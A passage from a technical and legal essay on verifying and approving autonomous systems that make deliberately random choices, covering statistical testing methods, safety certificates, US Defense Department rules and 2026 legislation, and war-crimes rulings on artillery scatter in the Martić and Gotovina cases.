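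### Failures too rare to wait for

Because the designers specify the probability of each random choice, testers can force a rare choice and run far fewer trials. Suppose the vehicle takes a third road, C, on 1 trip in 100, and the team wants to show that C adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. The team has to show that fewer than 1 in 100 trips on C fail, which takes 299 trips on C without a failure. With ordinary seeds, it would need about 29,900 trips to see C that often. Instead, it can force the vehicle to choose C 299 times and multiply the resulting bound by 0.01, the specified probability of choosing C.

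The forced trips have to resemble natural ones. If the vehicle mostly picks C in bad weather, the team has to force C in bad weather too.

This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which testers make dangerous events more common than they are in service and then weight the results to correct for it. If a run *x* has probability *f*(*x*) in service and *g*(*x*) in the test, a failure on that run counts as *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) of a failure:

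estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), summed over the failed runs

For example, a pedestrian might step out on 1 sortie in 200, and the vehicle might fail to stop in 1 of 10 such cases, so the probability of failure is 1 in 2,000 per sortie. To estimate that probability with a relative standard error of 10 percent, the team needs about 200,000 ordinary simulated sorties. If a pedestrian steps out on every simulated sortie and each failure counts as 1/200 of a failure, the team needs only 900 sorties.

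The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of 1 in 200, though. The Clopper-Pearson bound also no longer applies when the weights differ from run to run. If the testers guess wrong about where the failures are, they may sample the cases that actually fail even less than before and get an estimate that is much too low, with no sign of the error.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the random disturbances in a simulation. It is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for using improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely way to fail. One version controls the simulation only by choosing random seeds. This version should suit a random policy well, because the same search could look for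 the vehicle's own random choices that lead to the worst outcomes. The result is a list of failures to fix. If the search finds none, the team still has no bound on the failure rate, because the search may have missed some.

Testing takes too long to verify extremely low failure rates. Software whose failure could kill people typically has a limit of one failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing that it meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical model avoids this problem without assumptions that are just as hard to test.

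Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone has watched a system run for some number of hours without failing and knows nothing else about it, they should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. To claim much more, designers need another kind of evidence, such as a proof.

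### Certificates for a model of the system

A certificate is a mathematical function that proves a limit on the failure probability for a model of the system. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train one neural network as the certificate for another that controls the system.

The certificate assigns a nonnegative number to every state. It proves 99.9 percent safety if the number is at most 1 wherever the system starts, is at least 1,000 wherever the system is unsafe, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. A nonnegative number that starts at 1 and falls on average at every step has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000.

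To certify a policy at 99.9999 percent, the number assigned to each state has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones, and a function that steep is hard to check across a continuous space. Badings and colleagues used logarithms to reduce the rise to about 14, which let them verify some policies at that level. Reaching the same level by testing would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

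The proof assumes an exact model of how the system moves, a known distribution for the noise and a deterministic policy. Extending it to deliberate randomness looks feasible, because designers can treat each random draw as another source of noise whose distribution they know exactly. The extension is harder if the vehicle's choice can change abruptly between neighboring states, because the check relies on the policy varying smoothly.

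Designers rarely know the distribution of gusts or road friction that well. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, need exact equations of motion but only a sample of the disturbances. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with a stated confidence and allows a stated error.) To certify that the system stays safe at each step with probability 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − δ, they need

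*M* ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + *m*)

samples, where *m* is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. In one example with ε = 0.01, they certify a safety probability of about 95 percent over five steps, at 99.9 percent confidence.

That figure is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, so the guarantee weakens quickly as steps are added and falls to 40 percent over 90 steps. To certify 99.9 percent over 90 steps with 15 coefficients, the formula requires nearly 4 million samples. Measuring 4 million gusts may still be cheaper than driving 3,000 sorties, but the computation slows down as the samples increase, and at ε = 0.01 it already took almost eight minutes for a system with two variables. For a model of a jet engine, this method could not certify any starting state, even with ε at 0.99, so Wu and colleagues had to use a second method, which covers one step at a time.

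Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, remove this decay. They find a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of, then certify the chance of reaching it. From one starting point, they certify a 94 percent chance of staying safe forever, again at 99.9 percent confidence, while the earlier method's guarantee approaches zero beyond 100 steps. They also prove that if no such set exists, the system is certain to leave the safe region eventually. The method requires disturbances to fall within a known, bounded range, every part of which must be possible. The nine systems they tested had at most six variables, far fewer than a vehicle with cameras has.

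These certificates also assume that the disturbance at each step is independent of the one before. This is rarely true of wind, and it is not true of the vehicle's route, because one random draw at the depot affects every later step. Designers could account for the route by certifying each road separately and combining the results using the known probability of each road.

### When the field differs from the test

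GS and colleagues measured how a policy's failure rate changes with its conditions. They trained twelve policies, using four learning methods on each of three simulated robot tasks, and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in every setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the task or exceeded its safety budget. Incomplete tasks counted because a robot that gives up immediately never breaks a safety rule. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound on its failure rate of at most 5 percent, with 90 percent confidence jointly across nine noise settings.

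Without noise, two of the twelve policies passed. Another policy, which steered a simulated car, failed to complete the task in 1.6 percent of episodes and exceeded its safety budget in 3.0 percent. Either rate alone would have been acceptable, but the combined rate was 4.6 percent, with an upper bound of 5.1 percent, which was too high to pass. Without the correction for testing nine settings at once, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed.

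One of the two that passed, which had to guide a robot to a goal, failed in 2.9 percent of episodes. When GS and colleagues added random noise to its sensors, at 5 percent of their range, it failed in 39 percent. The 10,000 episodes had measured the first rate very precisely, but that rate did not predict the second. GS and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure on a real deployment.

Vincent and colleagues give a way to correct for simulator error. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the team adds α to its upper bound on the failure probability from simulation. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 0.0005, the simulated vehicle has to meet a limit of 1 in 2,000, which takes 5,990 runs without a failure. If α is 0.001 or more, no number of simulated runs is enough.

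α can be hard to determine, as Vincent and colleagues admit, and the values they tried ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, far too large for a limit like this one. To establish that α is below 0.0005, a team would need thousands of real sorties, enough to test the vehicle directly. Simulation is a cheap way to reject bad designs, but for small limits the final claim must rest mostly on real trials.

An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. If one sortie in ten is foggy, an average over the weather stops being representative once ambushers wait for fog. The answer is to test each permitted condition separately. With 20 conditions, that takes 59,900 clean runs in total if the vehicle must pass in all of them. If the team plans to approve whichever conditions pass and forbid the rest, it is again selecting by test results, so each condition needs 5,989 clean runs, or about 120,000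 in total.

Nobody can list every trick in advance, so the team also needs people to play the enemy and try to make the vehicle fail. Any failure they cause is informative, but if they cause none, the team can't calculate a probability of failure from their attempts. GS and colleagues included a bounded attack on the sensors and controls, and the goal-seeking policy failed only about 3 percent of the time. Ordinary random noise had done far more damage, so the attack was probably either weak or on a smaller scale, and surviving it is weak evidence that the policy would withstand a capable enemy.

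### Copies and updates

Testers can save time by running many vehicles at once. Ten vehicles that drive 300 sorties each provide 3,000 sorties' worth of evidence about flat tires. But if the software misreads a certain road sign, all ten will misread it, so their encounters with that sign count as only one trial. A design fault that the test misses will also be in every vehicle in service. Separate seeds keep the vehicles from all making the same random draws, but they don't help with a shared fault in perception.

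One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the software, so that the versions don't share their mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Paying for several versions therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Fielding a few vehicles first and adding more in stages is cheaper. This delays the full fleet but limits the damage a shared fault can do before someone notices it.

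A software update can change the policy, so strictly speaking the earlier runs tested a different system. A team that updates the vehicle every month and retests it fully needs 35,940 clean runs a year. In a simulator this may only take computing time, but on a test range it is hardly practical.

The alternative is to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and seeds, and count how often they behave differently. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

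P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions differ).

To reach 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence this way, the team can show that each term on the right is below 1 in 2,000 at 97.5 percent confidence. That takes 7,376 clean runs for each term, which is more than testing the new version from scratch would take. The comparison is worthwhile only if the old version already has a long, clean record in the field, because some of that record can then count as evidence for the new version.

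Even then, a trivial change can ruin the comparison. If the new version draws one extra random number at the start of a trip, all later draws shift, and the two versions choose different roads even though their probabilities are the same. Programmers can prevent this by giving each type of decision its own stream of random numbers.

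## What official test and approval rules require

In the United States, the main rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive has no provisions on deliberate randomness.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't cover mines or unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the supply vehicle. It would apply if the army put a gun on the vehicle and let the software choose targets.

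### Which random weapons need senior approval

Unless it falls into an exempt category, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

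The first time, the officials review the design and plans to check that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also break off an attack, or request an operator's input, if it can't finish within the intended time and area. The second time, they look at the results of tests under realistic conditions, a completed legal review and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. They also need a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

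The exemptions depend mostly on who picks the targets and what the targets are. How the weapon makes its choice doesn't matter, so random weapons end up in some odd places:

| What the system randomizes | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| The route of an unarmed vehicle | Outside the directive |
| The delay before a mine arms | Outside the directive |
| When a non-lethal jammer attacks enemy equipment | Not needed |
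| The order or timing of shots at targets an operator chose | Not needed |
| Whether a supervised base-defense gun fires at an incoming missile | Not needed |
| Which people or vehicles to attack, with no operator choosing | Needed twice |

A weapon that only shuffles the order of targets an operator has chosen (fourth row) counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition allows software to prioritize those targets and time the shots. This is surprising, since a random order of targets is among the riskier kinds of randomness. The department still requires semi-autonomous weapons to go through testing and legal review.

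The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing. Congress has since passed legislation on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### Acceptable failures and changed probabilities

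The department says it aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so it doesn't call for the lowest possible risk, which a system could reach by never firing. This standard suits a random policy fairly well, since whoever approves one has to accept some chance of a bad random choice. But the directive gives no number. It has the research under secretary oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so a program still needs its own testable requirement.

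The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. A weapon that makes an unlucky but approved random draw has performed as designed. But if the draw leads it to shoot someone the commander never meant to target, that is an unintended engagement whether or not anything malfunctioned. Testers should therefore count harmful outcomes as well as malfunctions, or their totals will omit the harm from approved draws.

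A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Under the directive, it is a matter of judgment whether an update that changes the probability of one option from 2/7 to 1/2 counts as a substantial difference.

The rules on retesting after fielding are no clearer. They allow for a new operational test of the whole system if its "state transition matrix" changes, meaning its ability to move from one operating state to another. Read literally, this condition would cover a change that makes a new action possible but not a change in the probability of an existing action. An approval should therefore state a permitted range for each probability, so that it clearly doesn't cover an update outside that range.

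### Randomness in the operational testing manual

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires testers to consider stochastic behavior because a learning algorithm can produce different models when developers train it more than once on the same inputs.

Variation between training runs is a different problem. Suppose developers train a route-choosing model twice, and one version always takes road A in the rain while the other always takes road B. Once they install one version, this source of variation is gone, and testers can test that version. The 2/7 vehicle, however, takes different roads even though it runs the same software every day.

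The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because the department considers test procedures for it the most mature. The department plans to update the manual when procedures for the excluded types mature.

The exclusion matters here because many reinforcement learning methods train stochastic policies directly, so a learned random policy will often fall outside the manual. The manual does cover a hand-derived 2/7 rule in an autonomous vehicle, but it has no procedure for checking the 2/7. If either system is a weapon, the directive requires realistic tests however the military acquires it, but the test team has to work out the method itself.

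Some measures in the manual, such as accuracy (the percentage of correct predictions or classifications), would also give misleading results. Suppose the answer key marks road B as correct every day because an ambush there does less damage. The 2/7 vehicle, which takes B five days in seven on average, scores about 71 percent. A vehicle that always takes B scores 100 percent, even though its predictable route makes it easier to ambush.

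Testers also have to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions. A user who always guesses B will be right 71 percent of the time, and nobody without inside knowledge of the generator can do better in the long run unless the randomness has a flaw. It would be more useful to check whether users know which roads the vehicle might take, and roughly how often it takes each, than to score their guesses.

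The manual's examples of advanced methods include differential testing, which compares similar implementations and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two fault-free copies of the vehicle with different random seeds will choose different roads on 41 percent of trips, so their disagreement doesn't indicate a fault. The method works if testers give both copies the same random numbers.

Combinatorial testing, another of the examples, aims to cover every interaction between inputs. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, darkness and an open market, make eight combinations. If testers run each combination once, the vehicle will take road A in only two or three runs on average, and has a 7 percent chance of never taking it. Testers can fix this by treating the road as a fourth input and forcing each choice, which takes 16 runs.

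### Whether the recommended methods still work

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing recommends statistical test design, runtime assurance, task-based certification and adversarial testing, among other methods. All four can be used with a random policy, but each needs some care.

Statistical test design means choosing the conditions for each run so that a limited number of runs shows the effect of each condition. Suppose a vehicle's software chooses randomly between road A, which takes 40 minutes, and road B, which takes 60, and the team wants to measure how much fog slows the vehicle. If the team ignores which road the vehicle took, it gets an average trip time of about 54 minutes, which is typical of neither road. The random choice also adds a standard deviation of 9 minutes to the travel times. If everything else adds only 3, the team needs about ten times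 as many runs to measure the effect of fog equally well. Recording the road and allowing for it in the analysis avoids most of these extra runs. Forcing the road does too, but the team then needs separate runs to test the random choice.

In runtime assurance, a simple, well-tested monitor checks the complicated software and overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe. This works well for enforcing limits on which actions the software may choose at all. For example, if the software selects the road past the school, the monitor can block that choice.

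However, each refusal changes the distribution. Suppose the monitor rejects road A whenever it detects a crowd there and sends the vehicle down road B. An enemy who can arrange a crowd on A every morning then knows the vehicle will take B and can wait there. The loss rises from the guaranteed average of 2.9 to 4 on every trip, the same as if the vehicle had never randomized. A monitor that instead delays the trip for a random time would be harder to exploit. With either monitor, the team should test and approve the policy with the monitor switched on, because the enemy will face the two together.

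A monitor that checks one action at a time also can't detect wrong probabilities. If the chance of taking A has drifted from 2/7 to 1/2, each trip still looks acceptable on its own. A sequential test with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction would need about 26 trips on average to detect the change, or nearly a month of daily deliveries.

Task-based certification approves a system for one task at a time, somewhat as pilots earn separate ratings for different aircraft. Its advantage for random policies is that the failure limit still holds if the probabilities change later. If the vehicle fails at most once in 1,000 trips on road A and at most once in 1,000 on road B, any random mixture of the two meets the same limit. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 failure-free runs on each road, or 5,990 in total, instead of 2,995 for the mixture as a whole. The random choice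 itself still needs a separate certificate.

Adversarial testing is the most important of the four for a system meant to defeat an observant enemy. The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A team playing the enemy for one afternoon can't adapt to a random policy, because it sees too few of the policy's random choices. The team should first watch a long series of trips and then place ambushes over, say, 100 more. If the policy works as designed, the average loss will exceed 3.6 by chance in at most about one such test in twenty. A higher average suggests that the team has found a pattern or that the vehicle isn't using the intended probabilities.

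### Changes to the rules in 2026

On June 5, 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on September 3, but no revised text seems to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

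A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, questioning whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Gallego also asked how the department would prevent harm to civilians and friendly forces if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. Shorter tests are a particular problem for systems with random behavior because they are more likely to miss rare draws.

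Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that would codify the directive's review process and set testing criteria. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and set up a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

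For a weapon that makes random choices, the record has to include the draw as well as the logic, because "attack target A with probability 2/7" doesn't explain why the weapon attacked A on a given occasion. The repository would also need a count of uneventful sorties. Five harmful events are about what a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows over 5,000 sorties, but they would be alarming over 500. Units might also fail to report a harmful draw from an approved distribution, since they could argue that the system behaved as its designers intended.

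None of this is law yet, as far as public records show. Senators withdrew a motion to take up the authorization bill on July 23, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a version that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. The bill will lapse unless the two chambers agree on a single text before the current Congress ends in early January, and the provisions on autonomy could change or be dropped before then.

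The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. Yet the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft.

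Under the directive, the military services carry out most of the testing. The test office sets standards, approves the plans for major programs and judges whether the results are good enough. A cut of that size would therefore mostly reduce independent checking. Random systems need more of this checking than most, because someone outside the program has to check whether the testers used a different random seed for each of 3,000 runs or the same seed for all of them. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create regional test hubs and a central register of test facilities, which might make it easier to find a test range but wouldn't replace the reviewers.

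The Pentagon is preparing to field autonomous systems faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would start work by October 2027. Officials intend to discuss with Congress, by the end of December, the command's powers to buy equipment. If no legislation follows, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers to the command under the memo.

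## Whether the accepted error of conventional weapons is a precedent

Artillery shells have always landed some distance from where they were aimed, and armies may lawfully use artillery. No rule covers deliberate randomness, so someone defending a system that acts partly at random might naturally argue that it deserves the same treatment, since it also produces a spread of outcomes with known probabilities. Whether this argument works depends on what courts and treaties have accepted.

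### How to measure scatter

The usual measure of a weapon's accuracy is its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the rounds fall. The CEP alone says nothing about how far away the other half land. Suppose the errors in range and direction are independent, average zero and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The chance that a round lands farther than *R* from the aim point is then

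P(distance > *R*) = e^(−*R*²/2σ²).

By definition this is one half when *R* equals the CEP, so the CEP is about 1.18σ and the formula becomes

P(distance > *R*) = 2^(−(*R*/CEP)²).

With a CEP of 100 meters, about 6 percent of shells land more than 200 meters out and about 0.2 percent, or 1 in 512, land more than 300 meters out. The probability never reaches zero, so no gun could meet an absolute ban like the one that keeps the supply vehicle's software from choosing the school road.

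The formula is least reliable for large misses, which often matter most to civilians. For a guided bomb with a CEP of 10 meters, it puts the chance of a miss of at least 200 meters at 2^−400, which is effectively zero. Guided bombs do sometimes miss by that much because a fin jams or someone types in the wrong coordinates, and the bell curve doesn't account for those causes.

### Failure rates written into rules

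A few rules accept a stated rate of failure, including one in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must be able to both destroy and deactivate themselves, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). For anti-personnel mines, the protocol's Technical Annex allows at most 10 percent to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and at most 1 in 1,000 to still function as a mine after 120 days. The treaty text, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, requires weapons to "strictly comply" with the annex.

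The rule therefore allows 1,000 out of 10,000 such mines to outlast the first month, and 10 to still be able to kill someone after four months. These limits apply to the design, so an injury from one of those 10 doesn't by itself show that the mine broke the rule. This is probably as close as treaty law comes to approving a distribution of outcomes.

Even a mine with a deliberately random timer could meet the limits. If the mine has the same chance of destroying itself each day and lasts 13 days on average, about 10 percent of such mines outlast 30 days and about 1 in 10,000 outlast 120. The treaty would still require the backup that deactivates the mine, and states that have joined the Ottawa Convention couldn't use it. But the annex limits only how long the danger lasts, so it isn't a precedent for a weapon that selects its victims at random.

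National policies are easier to undo than treaties. In 2008 the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left at most 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. For a weapon with 600 submunitions, that is at most six duds, compared with 30 at a 5 percent failure rate. In 2017, before the limit took effect, the Pentagon dropped it and let commanders keep using older stocks. It kept the 1 percent figure only as one way for new purchases to qualify. An accepted failure rate is much use as a precedent only if the government accepted it because it judged the risk tolerable, rather than because it had no better weapon available.

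Planning for individual attacks also uses probabilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires senior US commanders to use a set method when they judge whether an attack is proportionate. The method starts from tables of each weapon's collateral effects radius, which planners use to find the people and buildings at risk. The last of its five levels of analysis estimates casualties, using population densities and separate casualty factors for guided and unguided weapons. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that the military's targeting school still teaches from the same series of instructions and the same kind of tables.

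In simplified form, if 200 people are in the affected area and the factor is 0.1, planners expect 20 casualties, though the actual number could be zero or 60. Commanders therefore already approve attacks based on something like an average, which helps the case for random systems. But the average is only as accurate as the tables, and Defense Daily quotes a call to recalibrate the method if it systematically underestimates civilian casualties.

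An estimate of this kind also describes an attack on one target. If a policy picks one of three targets with equal probability, and planners expect 0, 1 and 20 civilian casualties at them, the average is 7. None of the three attacks is expected to cause close to 7 casualties, so the planners need a separate estimate for each target.

### The rockets on Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, examined scatter closely in two cases. The first was against Milan Martić, president of a self-declared Serb republic inside Croatia. On May 1, 1995, Croatian forces launched an offensive in Western Slavonia, part of the territory his government held. The next morning, Martić's army fired Orkan rockets, which scatter bomblets, into Zagreb without warning. They struck several streets in the center, a school, the airport and a village beside it. The attack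 killed five people and injured at least 160, according to the trial judgment. At midday on May 3, more rockets hit the area around the national theater and a children's hospital. They injured 54 people and killed two, including a bomb disposal technician who was trying to deactivate a bomblet outside the hospital.

The army reported firing at the presidential palace, the defense ministry and the airport. Its launchers stood about 50 kilometers away, close to the rocket's maximum range. An expert witness calculated from the firing tables that at 49 kilometers the rockets scatter by about 1,000 meters in every direction. Each rocket's bomblets cover about two hectares.

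If we generously assume that 1,000 meters is three times the CEP, nearly every rocket aimed at the palace lands within 1,000 meters of it, and about 6 percent land within 100 meters. The rest land elsewhere in a crowded city.

The trial judges found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets from that range, so it made no difference that Zagreb contained military targets. They also found that Martić knew what the rockets would do. They concluded from the weapon's inaccuracy and his knowledge of it that he had deliberately attacked civilians.

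On appeal, the defense relied on a UN memo that described a much smaller scatter, an ellipse of 180 by 165 meters. The appeals chamber of the ICTY (2008) replied that the memo contained no explanation of its figures and that scatter depends on range. It added that even the smaller ellipse would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable. The defense also argued that many armies had used similar weapons, but the chamber rejected this as irrelevant. That rejection is a problem for anyone who wants to defend a random system by citing common military practice.

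The Orkan's scatter was also known, which is awkward for the precedent. An expert could calculate the ellipse of its scatter from a printed table. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report by the Dutch peace organization PAX, discusses the rocket under the heading "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". Martić had no defense in the fact that the distribution was known, and his knowledge of the rocket's effects helped to convict him.

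### The 200-meter standard

The other case concerned Croatia's recapture of the surrounding region, the Krajina, in August 1995. Croatian artillery shelled four towns, including Knin, and many Serb civilians fled. In 2011 the trial judges convicted two commanders, Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, of crimes that included persecution and deportation, and sentenced them to 24 and 18 years in prison.

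The convictions depended heavily on a ruler. If a shell had landed within 200 meters of a legitimate target, the judges assumed that the gunners had aimed at that target. They counted every impact farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), the appeal judgment, goes through the testimony on accuracy that the trial judges had heard:

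| Witness | Weapon | Error described |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal causes, and 18 to 60 m more from each outside factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70 to 75 m in distance |
| Leslie, a UN officer in Knin | Guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 m is acceptable for a first shot |

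No witness had proposed 200 meters, and the trial judges didn't explain how they reached that figure. They used it for all four towns, although the distance to the guns varied by as much as eight kilometers and the rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns.

All five appeal judges agreed that the standard was mistaken, but they split three to two on the consequences, according to the court's summary, ICTY (2012). The majority held that without a reliable figure for the guns' error, the court couldn't rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a legitimate target. It added that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving military vehicles. The prosecution pointed to impacts 700 to 800 meters from any identified target, but the majority found reasonable doubt about even the most distant ones. It acquitted both men.

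The CEP formula shows why a fixed distance is a poor test. With a CEP of 75 meters, close to Rajčić's figure, fewer than 1 percent of shells land more than 200 meters from their target. If Leslie's 400 meters is three times the CEP, about 21 percent do. If 20 of 100 shells landed that far away, this would be strong evidence against the first gun's crew but ordinary for the second. Comparing the whole pattern of impacts with the scatter expected of each weapon at its actual range would have been a better test, but the court didn't have the data.

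The appeal judges said in a footnote that they took no position on which ranges of error are lawful, so the acquittals should not be read as approval of wide scatter in towns. They also declined to consider an argument that some artillery is inherently indiscriminate in a town, because the prosecution had raised it too late. The main lesson of the case is that anyone who judges an attack by a margin of error has to show where the margin came from. The designers of a random policy can derive the margin exactly for the software's choice, but like the gunners they need measurements for what happens after that choice.

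### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Armies may lawfully use weapons that scatter in a known way.
2. A stochastic policy is another source of known scatter.
3. Two sources of known scatter should face the same rules.
4. Armies may therefore use stochastic policies on the same terms as inaccurate weapons.

People who make the argument informally tend to leave out the third step, which carries much of the weight.

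Armies may use weapons with known scatter only under certain conditions. The Orkan ruling rested on the firing distance and the fact that the target was a city, as well as on the rocket itself, and the same launcher might be lawful against a tank column in open country. At best, then, the precedent supports approving a random policy only for particular surroundings, after someone has measured the spread in its behavior and judged it small enough for the place.

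### Chosen randomness and unwanted error

The most common objection to treating a weapon's scatter like the randomness in a policy is that scatter is unwanted. Engineers spend heavily to reduce it, whereas the designers of a random policy add randomness on purpose.

Defenders can reply that commanders choose scatter too. Suppose a house stands 200 meters from a target, and a commander uses an unguided shell with a CEP of 100 meters because a guided one with a CEP of 10 meters costs too much. The commander has knowingly raised the chance of missing by 200 meters or more from practically nothing to 6 percent, and the law of war doesn't require every army to buy the most accurate weapon on the market.

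Critics can answer that a commander only tolerates a shell's scatter and would gladly take one that never misses, while the designer of a random policy would turn down a perfectly predictable version because the enemy could predict it too. That does seem to be a real difference. But the designer wants to surprise the enemy and has no wish to endanger civilians, and would accept a version that surprised the enemy just as well and never made a dangerous choice. In both cases the risk to civilians is a side effect of something else the military wants, whether a cheap shell or a surprised enemy.

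Some conventional weapons are also designed to spread their effects. The Orkan's warhead scatters its bomblets over two hectares because it is meant to hit a wide area. This is a better parallel to a random policy than a stray shell is, but it does little to help those who defend such policies by citing conventional weapons, since more than 100 states have joined a 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions.

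A better reason to treat chosen randomness differently from weapon error is that designers can usually reduce it more easily. Halving a gun's CEP may take years of engineering and may be impossible at long range, whereas removing a dangerous option from a list in software takes minutes. Removing an option makes the system more predictable, which can be a serious drawback if there were only two options but hardly matters if there were 50. An army can often say truthfully that it had no more accurate shell, but it will rarely be able to say that its software had to include a road past a school.

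The defenders' best argument is that a 1 in 500 chance of dying is just as bad for the person at risk whether it comes from a gust of wind or a random number, so a rule that allowed only one would look arbitrary. This seems right about the size of the risk, but designers can change the random number's range, while they can't control the wind. The principle that armies should reduce risk to civilians where they can will therefore often require them to do more about a random policy than about a gun.

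### One aim point and several targets

A shell's scatter surrounds one aim point and thins out quickly with distance, so planners can draw a circle on the map and check who lives inside it. They can't draw such a circle for a stochastic policy that picks among targets, which is a problem for the claim that the policy is just another kind of scatter.

A hypothetical policy attacks one of two ammunition depots with equal probability, using bombs with a CEP of 10 meters. The depots are 2 kilometers apart, with a housing estate halfway between them. Every bomb lands about 1,000 meters from the midpoint, so the spread is as wide as the Orkan's scatter over Zagreb. Yet the estate is in almost no danger, because nobody aims there and the bombs rarely miss by much.

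The comparison favors random policies in one respect, because designers can give every unlawful target zero probability, while gunners can't make their shells avoid houses. The Orkan was so dangerous in central Zagreb because it could hit almost anything there.

In one respect, the comparison with conventional weapons weakens the case for stochastic systems. A person chooses the target before a shell is fired, so chance affects only how far the shell misses, whereas a stochastic policy that selects targets leaves whom the army attacks to chance. An attack on a barracks may still be lawful if a shell accidentally hits a house. If the software selects the house, the bomb lands where the system sent it, so the strike is not an error of aim.

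Defenders may answer that a person approved the whole list, so a person did choose. That answer works if the approver looked at each target and would have been willing to attack any of them, but not if the approver looked only at the average or if the software adds targets to the list as it finds them.

### Routes, timing and targets

For the route of an unarmed supply vehicle, which attacks nobody, ordinary safety standards are a closer precedent than scatter.

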